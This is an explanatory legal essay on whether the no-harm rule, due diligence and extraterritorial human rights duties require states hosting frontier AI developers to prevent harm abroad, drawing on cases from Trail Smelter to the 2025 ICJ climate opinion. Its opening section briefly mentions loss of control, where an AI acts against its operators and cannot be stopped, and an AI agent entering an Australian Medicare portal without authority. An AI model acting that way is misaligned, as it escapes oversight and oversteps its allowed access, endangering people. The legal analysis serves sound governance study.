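# The no-harm rule, extraterritorial human rights duties and frontier AI

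## What does international law ask of a state when companies on its soil endanger people abroad?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them (programs that use a model to take actions, such as running code or logging in to websites). A handful of states, chiefly the United States and China, host nearly all the companies that develop it. Oweke, who had earlier negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the technology in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* as "developed by a few but deployed to many". His examples are harms of everyday use, such as cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients in the Global South because its makers trained it on data from rich countries. Frontier models could lead to larger and more sudden harms, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or a power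 grid, a pathogen engineered with a model's help, or a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Any of these could kill people in countries that had no say over how the developer worked. Smaller incidents already cross borders, as when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in 2026.

Two bodies of international law are relevant to the host state, meaning the state where the developer works. Under the no-harm rule, also called the duty of prevention, a state must use due diligence to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. The rule goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration, a dispute over fumes from a Canadian smelter. Under human rights law, treaties that protect the right to life require a state to guard people against private parties as well as its own officials,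 and some human rights bodies hold that this protection extends to people abroad. No international court has yet ruled on how either body of law applies to a frontier AI developer.

### How a rule comes to bind a state

International law has no legislature, so the usual starting point for finding its rules is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. The article lists what the judges apply: treaties, custom and general principles of law.

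A treaty binds only the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and binds states generally, even without their signature. A custom exists when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law (*opinio juris*). Both are required, and each must be proved separately, according to the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a text by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. A state that clearly and persistently objected while the rule was forming is exempt for as long as it keeps objecting, as the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) also sets out.

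States have had little time to develop a practice on frontier AI, so a custom specific to AI would be hard to prove under the two-part test. Their silence doesn't prove much either, because a failure to react counts as acceptance only where states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Anyone who thinks the law already covers AI therefore has to argue from a general rule to the new case. The United Nations commentary permits some deduction of this kind, where a possible rule operates against the background of a broader one that states already accept, but it advises caution. Much of the disagreement about software and AI is over how far such deduction may go.

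General principles are ideas common to national legal systems, good faith being the stock example. They carry little of the argument on this subject.

Most of the texts people quote about harm across borders are evidence of what the law is or interpretations of a treaty, rather than any of those three things, and some carry more weight than others.

| Text | Who produces it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
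| Judgment | An international court or tribunal | Binds the parties to the case; evidence of the law for everyone else |
| Advisory opinion | The International Court of Justice, at the request of an authorised UN body; some other courts | Does not bind as a judgment does; often strong evidence of the law |
| International Law Commission text | Experts with a UN mandate to codify and develop international law | Not binding; may carry particular value |
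| General comment | A UN treaty body, such as the Human Rights Committee | An authoritative reading of its treaty, not binding |
| Views | The Human Rights Committee, on one person's complaint | Findings about a particular state, not binding in the way a judgment is |

When identifying custom, a judgment and an advisory opinion differ less than the table suggests. The United Nations commentary classes both as "decisions" and bases their value on the quality of the reasoning, the size of the majority and how they were received, above all by states. By those criteria, a careful advisory opinion can count for more than a thinly reasoned judgment between two other countries.

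The Commission's own texts need more care because its mandate covers both codifying existing law and developing it. An article may restate a rule or propose one, and the text alone doesn't always make clear which. How states received the work matters most here too. The UN General Assembly "took note" of the conclusions on custom and encouraged their dissemination, which is much less than turning them into a treaty.

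The legal weight of treaty bodies' views is even harder to determine, and it matters because some of the broadest statements about duties to people abroad come from these bodies. In its 2010 *Diallo* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that it should give great weight to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations but was not obliged to follow them. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it departed from another treaty body's reading of the convention on racial discrimination. The International Law Commission has since addressed the works of expert bodies in its *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), which was still a provisional draft in May of that year.

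### The company's act and the state's failure

Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for conduct only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own act.

International law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to a state. The International Law Commission observes in its commentary that international law could in theory have made states answerable for everything their nationals and companies do. It avoids this to limit responsibility to what a state does as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Incorporation in California does not make a developer an organ of the United States. But if a developer acts under a government's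 direction, instigation or control, for example by writing malware on a ministry's orders, its conduct can be attributed to the state.

A state is still responsible for its own failures to act. In 1923, gunmen killed the chairman and several members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil. In the *Tellini* case, a commission of jurists appointed under the League of Nations found that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue and punish the criminal. Greece could therefore be responsible only for its own neglect, since the killings were not its act. The International Law Commission notes that cases about omissions are at least as common as cases about positive acts. Its examples include Iran's inaction over the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran and Albania's failure to warn ships of mines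 in its waters.

Suppose a chemical plant stands on a river a few kilometres above a border, and poison from its tanks kills people who drink the water downstream. If the upstream government runs the plant, the poisoning may be the state's own act. If a private firm runs it, the state's responsibility depends on what the government did to prevent the harm. If government inspectors reported corroded tanks two years earlier and the ministry did nothing, the state is responsible for its own neglect. If the ministry instead set sensible standards, inspected regularly and ordered repairs, and a sound valve failed in a way no engineer had reason to expect, the state has probably breached no obligation, even though just as many people died.

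Showing that the plant complied with every local regulation would not help the upstream government. National law cannot excuse a breach of international law, and weak regulations may be the failure at issue. Likewise, a host state with no AI statute could not defend itself by arguing that the developer broke no law.

### Due diligence and the obligation of conduct

The two ministries differ in due diligence, the standard of care that requires a state to take the reasonable measures available to it, given the risk, its knowledge and its capacity. A duty with this standard is an obligation of conduct. A state breaches it by failing to take due care, and the occurrence of harm is not enough to establish a breach. An obligation of result is stricter. If a treaty requires its parties to enact a uniform law, a party that has not done so by the deadline is in breach, however hard its government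 tried.

According to Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, how much care a state must take depends on its knowledge of the harm or the risk, its capacity to adopt measures, its control over the source, the degree of the risk, the severity of the potential harm, and any vulnerability or special quality of those whom the duty protects. For a rich host state, most of these factors point towards a demanding standard, because the company's offices and staff are within reach of the state's inspectors and courts and the worst outcomes are very severe. People dispute the degree of the risk and, to a lesser extent, what governments know about it.

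Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by members of the Partnership on AI (a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together), says international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow others to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. It concedes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, whereas an agent may act unpredictably. How serious this difficulty is depends on how precisely a government must foresee the harm. The ministry on the river did not need to know which tank would leak, and in the case of the Albanian mines it was enough that the state "knew, or must have known" of them. A government that has read a developer's own warnings about its models would struggle to plead ignorance of the general danger, though it might fairly do so for a particular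 failure.

A state breaches some duties as soon as it fails to act, and others only if the feared event then happens. The International Law Commission offers no general rule for telling them apart and leaves the matter to the content of each obligation. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, the distinction determines whether a state can already be in breach for failing to prevent it.

### Two meanings of "jurisdiction"

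In ordinary international law, a state's jurisdiction is its power to make and enforce law. The United States has that power over a laboratory in San Francisco. Jurisdiction has roughly the same meaning in the no-harm rule, which applies to activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, wherever the victims are.

In human rights law, jurisdiction is a relation between a state and a person, and a state owes treaty rights only to people with whom it has that relation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the right to life, requires each state to protect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". If a Californian company's AI agent attacks a hospital in Manila and cuts its power, whether the United States owes a patient there any rights under the Covenant depends on whether the patient is within US jurisdiction.

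The two meanings of "jurisdiction" are easy to confuse. The United States' jurisdiction over the company does not by itself show that the patient is within US jurisdiction and therefore owed a duty. Some human rights bodies hold that control over the source of a harm can bring its victims abroad within a state's jurisdiction, but that legal conclusion has to be argued for, and other bodies have rejected it.

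### Duties to states and duties to persons

A state can owe international obligations to one state, several states, individuals or the international community as a whole. It owes the no-harm duty to other states. In the river case, the claim therefore belongs to the downstream government, which may pursue it, trade it for something else or drop it. The families of the dead have no claim of their own under the rule. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and only if they have accepted its authority to decide the dispute.

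A state owes human rights duties to people. The dead villager had a right to life, and her family may be able to complain to a human rights body without asking their government, provided that the upstream state has accepted a complaints procedure and that she fell within its jurisdiction. Most such claims from abroad run into difficulty over these conditions. The no-harm rule does not require victims to meet equivalent conditions, and it covers damage to property and the environment as well as deaths.

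Just Security's article slightly blurs the line between duties owed to states and duties owed to individuals by describing a single due diligence obligation to prevent harm to other states and to companies and individuals in other countries. The no-harm rule protects those individuals through their state. A duty owed to them directly has to come from elsewhere, most likely from human rights law, which the article says only "arguably" applies across borders.

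### What "counting harms abroad" could mean

The first question is whether the no-harm rule and extraterritorial human rights duties apply to private frontier AI development at all. If they do, the second is whether they require a host state to count deaths and damage abroad, where "count" can mean three different things.

- A legislature can include foreign harms in a law's definition of harm. A statute on catastrophic risk would then cover fifty deaths in Lagos as it covers fifty in Chicago.
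- Officials can weigh foreign harms in risk decisions, for instance when they decide how strict a developer's safeguards must be or whether to stop a release.
- A state can give foreign victims a remedy, by letting them sue or complain and obtain compensation.

A state can do any of these without the others. The upstream ministry might set discharge limits with the downstream villages in mind, while the state's courts refuse to hear the villagers' claims. Or the courts might hear those claims years after the poisoning, although the state issued permits without considering anyone beyond the border.

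## Where does the no-harm rule come from, and what have courts said it requires?

An arbitral tribunal stated an early version of the no-harm rule in a dispute over a smelter, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has since restated it in cases about naval mines, nuclear weapons, pulp mills, a border road and the climate. No treaty created the rule. The smelter and naval mines cases are weaker authority than their fame suggests, because the losing states had not contested the principle. The later decisions are stronger authority, but they concern the environment.

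### The Trail Smelter arbitration

A Canadian company smelted zinc and lead at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. Sulphur dioxide from its stacks drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. In 1935 the two governments signed a convention in which Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932. The convention also set up a tribunal of three (an American, a Canadian and a Belgian) to decide whether the smelter had done further damage, whether it had to stop causing damage, under what rules it should operate, and what compensation was due.

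The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains the tribunal's two awards. In 1938 the tribunal granted the United States $78,000 for damage to land between January 1932 and October 1937. It rejected the claims for livestock and for property in the town of Northport because the United States had not proved them. It also refused to compensate businesses whose customers had grown poorer, because it considered their losses too indirect and remote. The United States also sought the cost of its own investigations as damages for the violation of its sovereignty. The tribunal held that the convention did not cover those costs and left open whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty.

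Lawyers still quote the 1941 award, in which the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's land, or to people or property there. This holds only if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air or water pollution, so it borrowed from the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states. The phrase about clear and convincing evidence comes from a case in which New York sued New Jersey over pollution of New York Bay and lost for lack of proof. In a case closer to the facts at Trail, Georgia had sued two copper companies whose smelters were across the border in Tennessee.

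The tribunal cited a less well-known Swiss dispute, in which the canton of Soleure objected that a shooting range in neighbouring Argovia endangered its territory. The Swiss federal court first stopped the shooting, then allowed it again after improvements, and refused to require Argovia to remove all danger. It held that nobody could demand more precautions near the border than in a canton's interior. On that reasoning, a neighbour's inhabitants are entitled to as much protection as one's own, but not more.

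The tribunal then wrote detailed operating rules for the smelter. Two tables set the maximum tons of sulphur it could emit per hour, according to the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. If a recorder between Trail and the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for forty minutes during the growing season, with the wind unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or shut down completely if turbulence was bad. Both governments received monthly summaries of the smelter's operation, and investigators from either could inspect it. The United States had wanted a fixed payment whenever the recorded concentrations passed a certain level, but the tribunal refused because it thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

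The case has several weaknesses as a precedent. The tribunal noted that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, so nobody had to argue about why a state should be responsible for a private company's fumes. In 1941 the tribunal added, in one sentence, that Canada had a duty apart from the convention to see that the smelter's conduct conformed to international law, but Canada had not questioned the general principle. The convention also required the tribunal to apply American law alongside international law and to consider the governments' wish for a solution just to everyone concerned. This gave the tribunal more freedom than a court would have in deciding a contested claim under customary law alone.

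The tribunal also did not set a standard of care. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's own conduct. It ruled that the United States should be compensated for any damage after October 1940, even if the smelter had followed every operating rule, once the two governments had agreed how to handle such claims. This resembles an obligation of result, and the ICJ later took a different approach.

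### The Corfu Channel mines

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. By Britain's count, 44 officers and men died and 42 were injured. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and found no mines. When it swept again three weeks after the explosions, it found 22.

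The ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) considers three arguments Britain made against Albania. Britain barely tried to prove the first, that Albania, which had no navy, had laid the mines itself. It argued harder that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Its witness, a former Yugoslav officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded, but the Court held that his evidence was not certain enough to support so grave a charge. The Court never established who laid the mines. Britain's last argument was that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

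The Court would not presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because they lay in its waters. A state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and it does not shift the burden of proof. But because such control keeps the victim state from gathering direct evidence, the Court allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

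Albania had watched the channel closely for months, and one of its batteries had fired at British cruisers in May 1946. After the minefield was discovered, Albania protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. The Court sent naval experts to the coast, who calculated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had passed within about 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night, the experts tested whether lookouts at a monastery above the bay would have noticed the minelayers. Observers there heard the engine of a small blacked-out ship at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570 metres. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

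The Court held that Albania's knowledge of the minefield obliged it to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. It based this duty on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory ..." for acts that violate the rights of other states. Albanian lookouts had reported the ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but the authorities did nothing. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to *International Court of Justice* (1949), a note in the journal *International Organization*.

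The judgment matters for frontier AI because its principle covers any use of a state's territory that violates other states' rights, not just pollution. It applies even when the state played no part in the act and the person responsible remains unknown. A government that suspects danger inside a foreign laboratory would also have much the same difficulty with evidence as Britain had.

In Corfu Channel, the Court had little reason to examine how far the duty went, because Albania's counsel had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known about the mines in time to give a warning. The obligation concerned what a state knowingly allows, and the Court did not say that a state must look for dangers it has not noticed. The Court also held that Britain's minesweeping in November had violated Albanian sovereignty.

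### From the Stockholm Declaration to the Nuclear Weapons opinion

In 1972 a United Nations conference adopted the Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment. Its Principle 21 affirms states' sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies, and their responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction.

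The declaration is not a treaty and is not binding, but its wording shaped later law. It extended the rule from fumes to activities of every kind, and from neighbouring land to areas no state owns, such as the high seas. But it was narrower than the older cases in one respect. Principle 21 covers damage to the environment, whereas the Trail Smelter tribunal had included injury to persons and property, and the ICJ in 1949 had referred to the rights of other states in general.

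In 1996 the ICJ restated this language as law. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion, the Court recognised that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control, and said that this obligation is part of international environmental law. No state was accused of breaching the obligation, and the Court's brief statement did not explain what a government had to do to fulfil it. The Court explained most of that in two later disputes between neighbouring states.

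### Pulp mills and a border road

In 2005, Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills, on the bank of the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina strongly objected. The mill began production in November 2007 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). The 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty between the two countries, required them to work through a joint commission.

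According to the press release on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to co-operate with Argentina and the joint commission while it was planning the mills. The court also found that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the environment by authorising the mill that was built.

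The treaty governed most of the dispute, but the Court also described the customary rule. It held that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities in its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. The Court explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to show some vigilance in enforcing them and in supervising public and private operators. As Payne emphasises, the Court also recognised a duty under international law to carry out an environmental impact assessment for a project that may cause significant harm across a border. Argentina and Uruguay had agreed that an assessment was necessary, so they offered little resistance on this point too. The Court left the content of an assessment largely to each state's own law.

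*Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2015) joined two cases about the San Juan River, which runs along the countries' border. Costa Rica's complaints included Nicaragua's dredging of the river, and Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had built a road beside it. The Court set out the order in which the procedural duties apply.

1. Before it begins an activity, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm.
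2. If there is such a risk, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the state that may suffer the harm and consult it in good faith where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures.

The Court also said that these steps apply to proposed activities generally, not only to industrial plants. Nicaragua had no duty to assess its dredging programme, because the programme carried no risk of significant harm. Costa Rica did have a duty to assess its road, because such a long road so close to the river posed an evident risk. It breached that duty by building the road without an assessment, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm.

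In both cases, the Court found that the defendant had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive ones. A state can therefore breach the rule by failing to assess a risk or consult its neighbour, even if nobody shows that damage followed. For a danger that has not yet materialised, such as a catastrophe involving frontier AI, a procedural claim would be easier to prove than a claim for harm, but it would lead to a weaker remedy. The Court's remedy for the procedural breaches was a declaration that they had occurred, and Uruguay did not have to dismantle its mill.

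### The climate opinion of 2025

The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, contains the court's fullest account of the duty to prevent harm. The judges were unanimous, which strengthens the opinion as evidence of custom. They did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law.

Several governments argued that the customary duty did not apply to climate change, because it covered direct harm from one country to another, as in the Court's earlier cases, whereas climate change is global and cumulative. In 2025 the Court rejected this argument, relying on a passing remark in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the duty also protects areas beyond national control. It reasoned that the duty therefore could not be limited to direct cross-border harm.

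The Court confirmed that the duty is an obligation of conduct, requiring a state to employ "all means reasonably available" to it. A state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism that regulate private operators as well as public ones. As in Besson's account, the required effort grows with the risk and with the state's capacity. Limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state from the duty.

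Two further points go beyond the older cases. First, the duty arises from a risk of significant harm, so it can exist before anyone has suffered damage. Second, due diligence requires states, within their capabilities, to seek the scientific information they need to judge how probable and how serious the harm would be. A government that did not know of a danger would now have to explain why it had not tried to find out, whereas after *Corfu Channel* it might have argued that it answered only for dangers it knew of. The Court also treated precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires.

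The ICJ described the standard for the climate as "stringent", on grounds specific to that problem. It reasoned that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, establish the risk beyond dispute, and that the risk is urgent and affects every state.

The ICJ held that a risk of significant harm can come from the combined effect of acts by various states and by private actors under their jurisdiction or control, even if it is difficult to identify one state's share. States must therefore assess how the activities they plan or permit may combine with others. This counters the argument that a single polluter's contribution changes nothing. The finding concerns whether the duty exists. The ICJ left questions of causation, and of how to divide responsibility among contributors once harm has occurred, to individual cases.

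UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary by the United Nations' information centre in Brussels, points out that these duties also bind states outside the main climate agreements, because they rest on custom as well as on treaties. A government that left those agreements would still have these duties.

### How much of the opinion depends on the environment?

On a narrow reading, the opinion has little to do with AI. The General Assembly asked about greenhouse gases, and the Court answered with a duty to prevent significant harm "to the environment", referring to the environment throughout its statements of the rule. It even describes *Trail Smelter* as the first recognition of a duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm, although the tribunal in that case had mentioned persons and property.

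Parts of the Court's reasoning come from outside environmental law, though. The passage about "all means reasonably available" is a quotation from its 2007 judgment on Serbia's failure to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, so due diligence is not confined to pollution. The ICJ also placed *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines and warships, in the line of decisions behind the environmental duty. When summarising the arguments before it, the Court mentioned a general no-harm principle from which it had derived the duty to protect the environment.

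That last phrase gives only weak support for applying the rule to new technologies, because it appears in the Court's account of what most participants had argued, and the Court then decided the point on the narrower basis of its 1996 opinion. The 1949 judgment remains the stronger argument for a general rule.

The stringent standard is harder to apply to AI than the general duty is, because it depends on a scientific consensus that has no equivalent for catastrophic AI risk. The Court's reasoning on cumulative harm may not fit a race among developers in several countries, each adding a little to a shared danger. The Court called the climate risk distinct because activities in all states contribute to it, whereas only a handful of states host frontier developers. The reasoning could still support the simpler proposition that a state does not escape its duty merely because other states and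 companies contribute to the same risk.

### Harm to places that belong to no state

Principle 21 had extended the older rule to areas beyond national jurisdiction, and a month after the climate opinion, a private association of international lawyers, the Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), adopted a resolution on harm to those areas. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. The Institute's resolutions are not binding. This one stresses the need for both "clarification and progressive development" of the rules, so some of its articles may go further than existing law.

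Much of the Institute's text follows the ICJ. States must exercise due diligence over public and private operators, and if there are plausible indications that an activity may cause harm, they must have its risks assessed before it begins. The Institute defines risk to include a low probability of disastrous impacts as well as a high probability of significant ones, much as the International Law Commission's 2001 articles do. A state that learns of such a risk must notify all other states, because the harm would not be confined to one neighbour, and must inform the public as far as possible. The Institute also considers that every state may hold a violator to account.

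The resolution defines the environment as physical, natural elements such as water, air, soil, plants and animals. A cyberattack that disabled an undersea cable would therefore fall outside the resolution unless it also damaged the surrounding sea.

### The elements of the rule

Taken together, the decisions support these propositions, most securely where the harm is environmental:

- A state must take care over activities in its territory or under its jurisdiction or control, including those of private companies.
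- The duty begins with a risk of significant harm, which depends on probability and severity together. The "serious consequence" of *Trail Smelter* has given way to this lower threshold.
- The standard is due diligence, so a state must use the means reasonably available to it.
- Laws alone are insufficient without enforcement and supervision of operators.
- A state must look for risks before an activity begins, assess them if they may be significant, and notify and consult the states exposed to them. It can breach these duties even if no harm follows.
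- A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A court can infer its knowledge from circumstantial evidence, though not from territorial control alone.
- Harm that builds up from many sources does not release the individual contributors from the duty.

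## What must a state do under the 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm?

The ICJ has explained the no-harm rule only as far as each case required. The fullest written version is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Its nineteen articles set out what a government should do before a dangerous activity begins, while it continues and in an emergency. The Commission calls the state where the activity takes place the "State of origin", which for frontier AI means the host state. The articles are written as a treaty, but states have never adopted them as one, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover AI.

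### Origin and legal status

The law of state responsibility deals with wrongful acts, but a state can also cause serious damage abroad through lawful activities carried out with due care, such as running a nuclear reactor. In 1973 the UN General Assembly recommended a separate study of such cases, according to *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, a summary by the Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 1978.

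The International Law Commission took 23 years to agree on the articles on prevention. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the project from 1997 as Special Rapporteur (the expert who drafts texts for the Commission to debate), recounts the disputes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that other states should have no claim against a state just because it skipped a required step. His successor, Julio Barboza, dropped this proposal but still held that other states could seek redress only if harm followed. The International Court of Justice has since found states in breach of procedural duties without proof of harm.

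Governments also argued about what a host state must know. Their example was the gas disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, controlled by the American company Union Carbide. In 1989 Barboza proposed that a state should answer only for risks that it knew of or had the means of knowing. He later proposed to presume such knowledge unless the evidence showed otherwise. This did not satisfy many developing countries, which often had no way of assessing what multinational companies were doing on their soil. A frontier AI developer probably also knows more about its models than its regulator does, although a rich host state has far better means of finding out than those countries did.

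In 1997 a working group recommended splitting the subject and finishing prevention first. The Commission completed the articles on prevention in 2001 and a separate set of principles on compensation in 2006.

The International Law Commission had designed the articles as a framework convention, but the General Assembly only took note of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts* reports that in 2022 governments were still divided between a binding framework and non-binding standards. In that debate, the United States called the articles and the 2006 principles "positive, innovative steps", but said that the Commission had not designed them as the basis of a global treaty (Bigge 2022, *U.S. Remarks at a Meeting of the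 Sixth Committee*). The word "innovative" suggests that the United States did not regard them as law that already bound it.

Pemmaraju argues that court decisions have since made the articles' main principles part of customary international law. He lists due diligence, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and a duty to cooperate that includes informing, consulting and negotiating with the states at risk. The articles were his own project, so he is not a neutral judge, but the ICJ's decisions do support him on due diligence, assessment, notification and consultation, at least for environmental harm. They give much less support to the more detailed provisions, such as the six-month wait in Article 8 or the rule on foreign victims in Article 15, so those provisions are better evidence of good practice than of binding law.

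### Which activities the articles cover

Under Article 1, the articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, that take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, and that involve a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences.

The articles contain no list of dangerous activities. The International Law Commission considered including one but thought it would be incomplete and would soon go out of date as technology changed. The Commission also thought that risk depends mostly on how and where people carry out an activity. The articles therefore do not exclude AI merely because they do not mention it.

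Because the articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, the state at risk can demand precautions without having to show that the activity is unlawful. A host state that neglects its precautions may breach its own duty, but that does not make the activity unlawful.

Article 2 defines the risk of significant transboundary harm to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The threshold depends on probability and magnitude combined. A factory that will almost certainly foul a foreign town's water supply meets it, and so does a dam with a small chance of bursting and drowning a city across the border. A very low probability of merely significant harm does not. The Commission gave no figures and did not define "disastrous" or say how improbable a disaster must be before the duty no longer applies. It did have in mind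 "ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely cause harm but may cause grave harm when they do. If the articles apply to frontier AI, most of the feared catastrophes would qualify as low-probability disasters rather than likely harms.

Risk is also judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a company cannot take its activity outside the articles by underestimating the danger. But harm doesn't prove that there was such a risk if no informed observer could have been aware of it at the time. An activity can also become risky later. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that scientists may discover a weakness in a structure previously thought to be sound. Similarly, researchers might find a dangerous capability in an AI model months after its release.

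**Significant harm.** "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something such as human health, industry, property, the environment or agriculture in another state, and that effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. States have to tolerate lesser impacts from each other. The Commission concedes that the word is ambiguous and involves a value judgment, which may change as people come to value something more highly. The deaths and attacks on hospitals that people fear from frontier AI would usually meet this threshold. The threshold matters more for small intrusions, such as an AI agent briefly accessing a foreign database without authorisation.

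Transboundary harm can occur between states that do not share a border. The definition also covers harm to another state's ships or platforms on the high seas, but not harm to the high seas themselves. Pemmaraju recalls that Barboza considered including damage to areas beyond national control, but such damage did not fit easily within the subject when it had no measurable physical effects on people, property or resources under some state's control.

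The articles apply only to activities that risk causing harm through their physical consequences. The Commission added this condition to keep the project manageable, and in particular to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. If a central bank's interest rates bankrupt firms abroad, the articles don't apply. The activity must itself have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow directly from that quality. The commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile. Storing weapons does not entail using them in war, so their use is not a consequence of the storage. But the explosives could go off by accident, and that danger is inherent in the materials. This condition is the main obstacle in the text to applying the articles to AI, because lawyers disagree about whether harm done through software can satisfy it.

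### Prevention and cooperation (Articles 3 to 5)

Article 3 obliges the host state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at any event to minimise the risk. The state must try to prevent the harm altogether, and may settle for reducing the risk to the lowest point only if it cannot fully prevent the harm. The standard is due diligence, and in general the state does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could foresee. But it has a continuing duty to identify activities that carry the risk, including those it does not yet recognise as dangerous.

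The International Law Commission describes the required care as that of "a good Government". Even a government with few resources must monitor hazardous activities to some extent. A procedure that is reasonable now may not be reasonable later, so governments have to keep up with technology and science.

A government also cannot judge its diligence only by its own habits, as an arbitration over the American Civil War illustrates. British shipyards had built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the United States claimed that Britain had failed in its duties as a neutral state. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The United States, now a leading host of AI developers, argued for a stricter standard that required care in proportion to the magnitude of the matter, active vigilance and the use of every means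 in the state's power. The tribunal seems to have preferred the American definition, and it criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient.

States rarely admit a lack of due diligence over a private company, but Switzerland did so after pollution from Sandoz reached the Rhine in 1986. It acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry well enough to prevent the accident.

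Article 4 requires the host state and the states at risk to cooperate in good faith and, where necessary, to seek help from an international organisation. Article 5 requires them to pass laws, take administrative action and set up suitable monitoring. Where a private company carries out the activity, the host state must create and apply an appropriate regulatory framework, but it need not take part in running the activity. The Commission expects the company to pay for prevention and the state to pay for supervision.

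### Authorisation and assessment (Articles 6 and 7)

A host state must require its prior authorisation, in whatever legal form it chooses, for any activity the articles cover. It must also require authorisation for a major change to such an activity, and for a change that would make a harmless activity dangerous. The Commission's examples of a major change include the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity.

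Activities already under way when a state adopts the articles also need authorisation. The state may give operators time to comply and may decide whether they must stop in the meantime. If an operator breaks the terms of its authorisation, the state must take appropriate action, including ending the authorisation where necessary.

Article 7 requires a state to base any decision to authorise an activity on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. National law largely determines what the assessment contains, but the assessment must evaluate the effects on people, property and the environment in other states. One that covered only domestic casualties would therefore not meet the requirement.

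Operators normally carry out the risk assessment, following the state's guidelines. But the Commission presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate the assessment and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If a regulator approved a developer's flawed safety report without serious scrutiny, the host state could not then deny responsibility for the approval.

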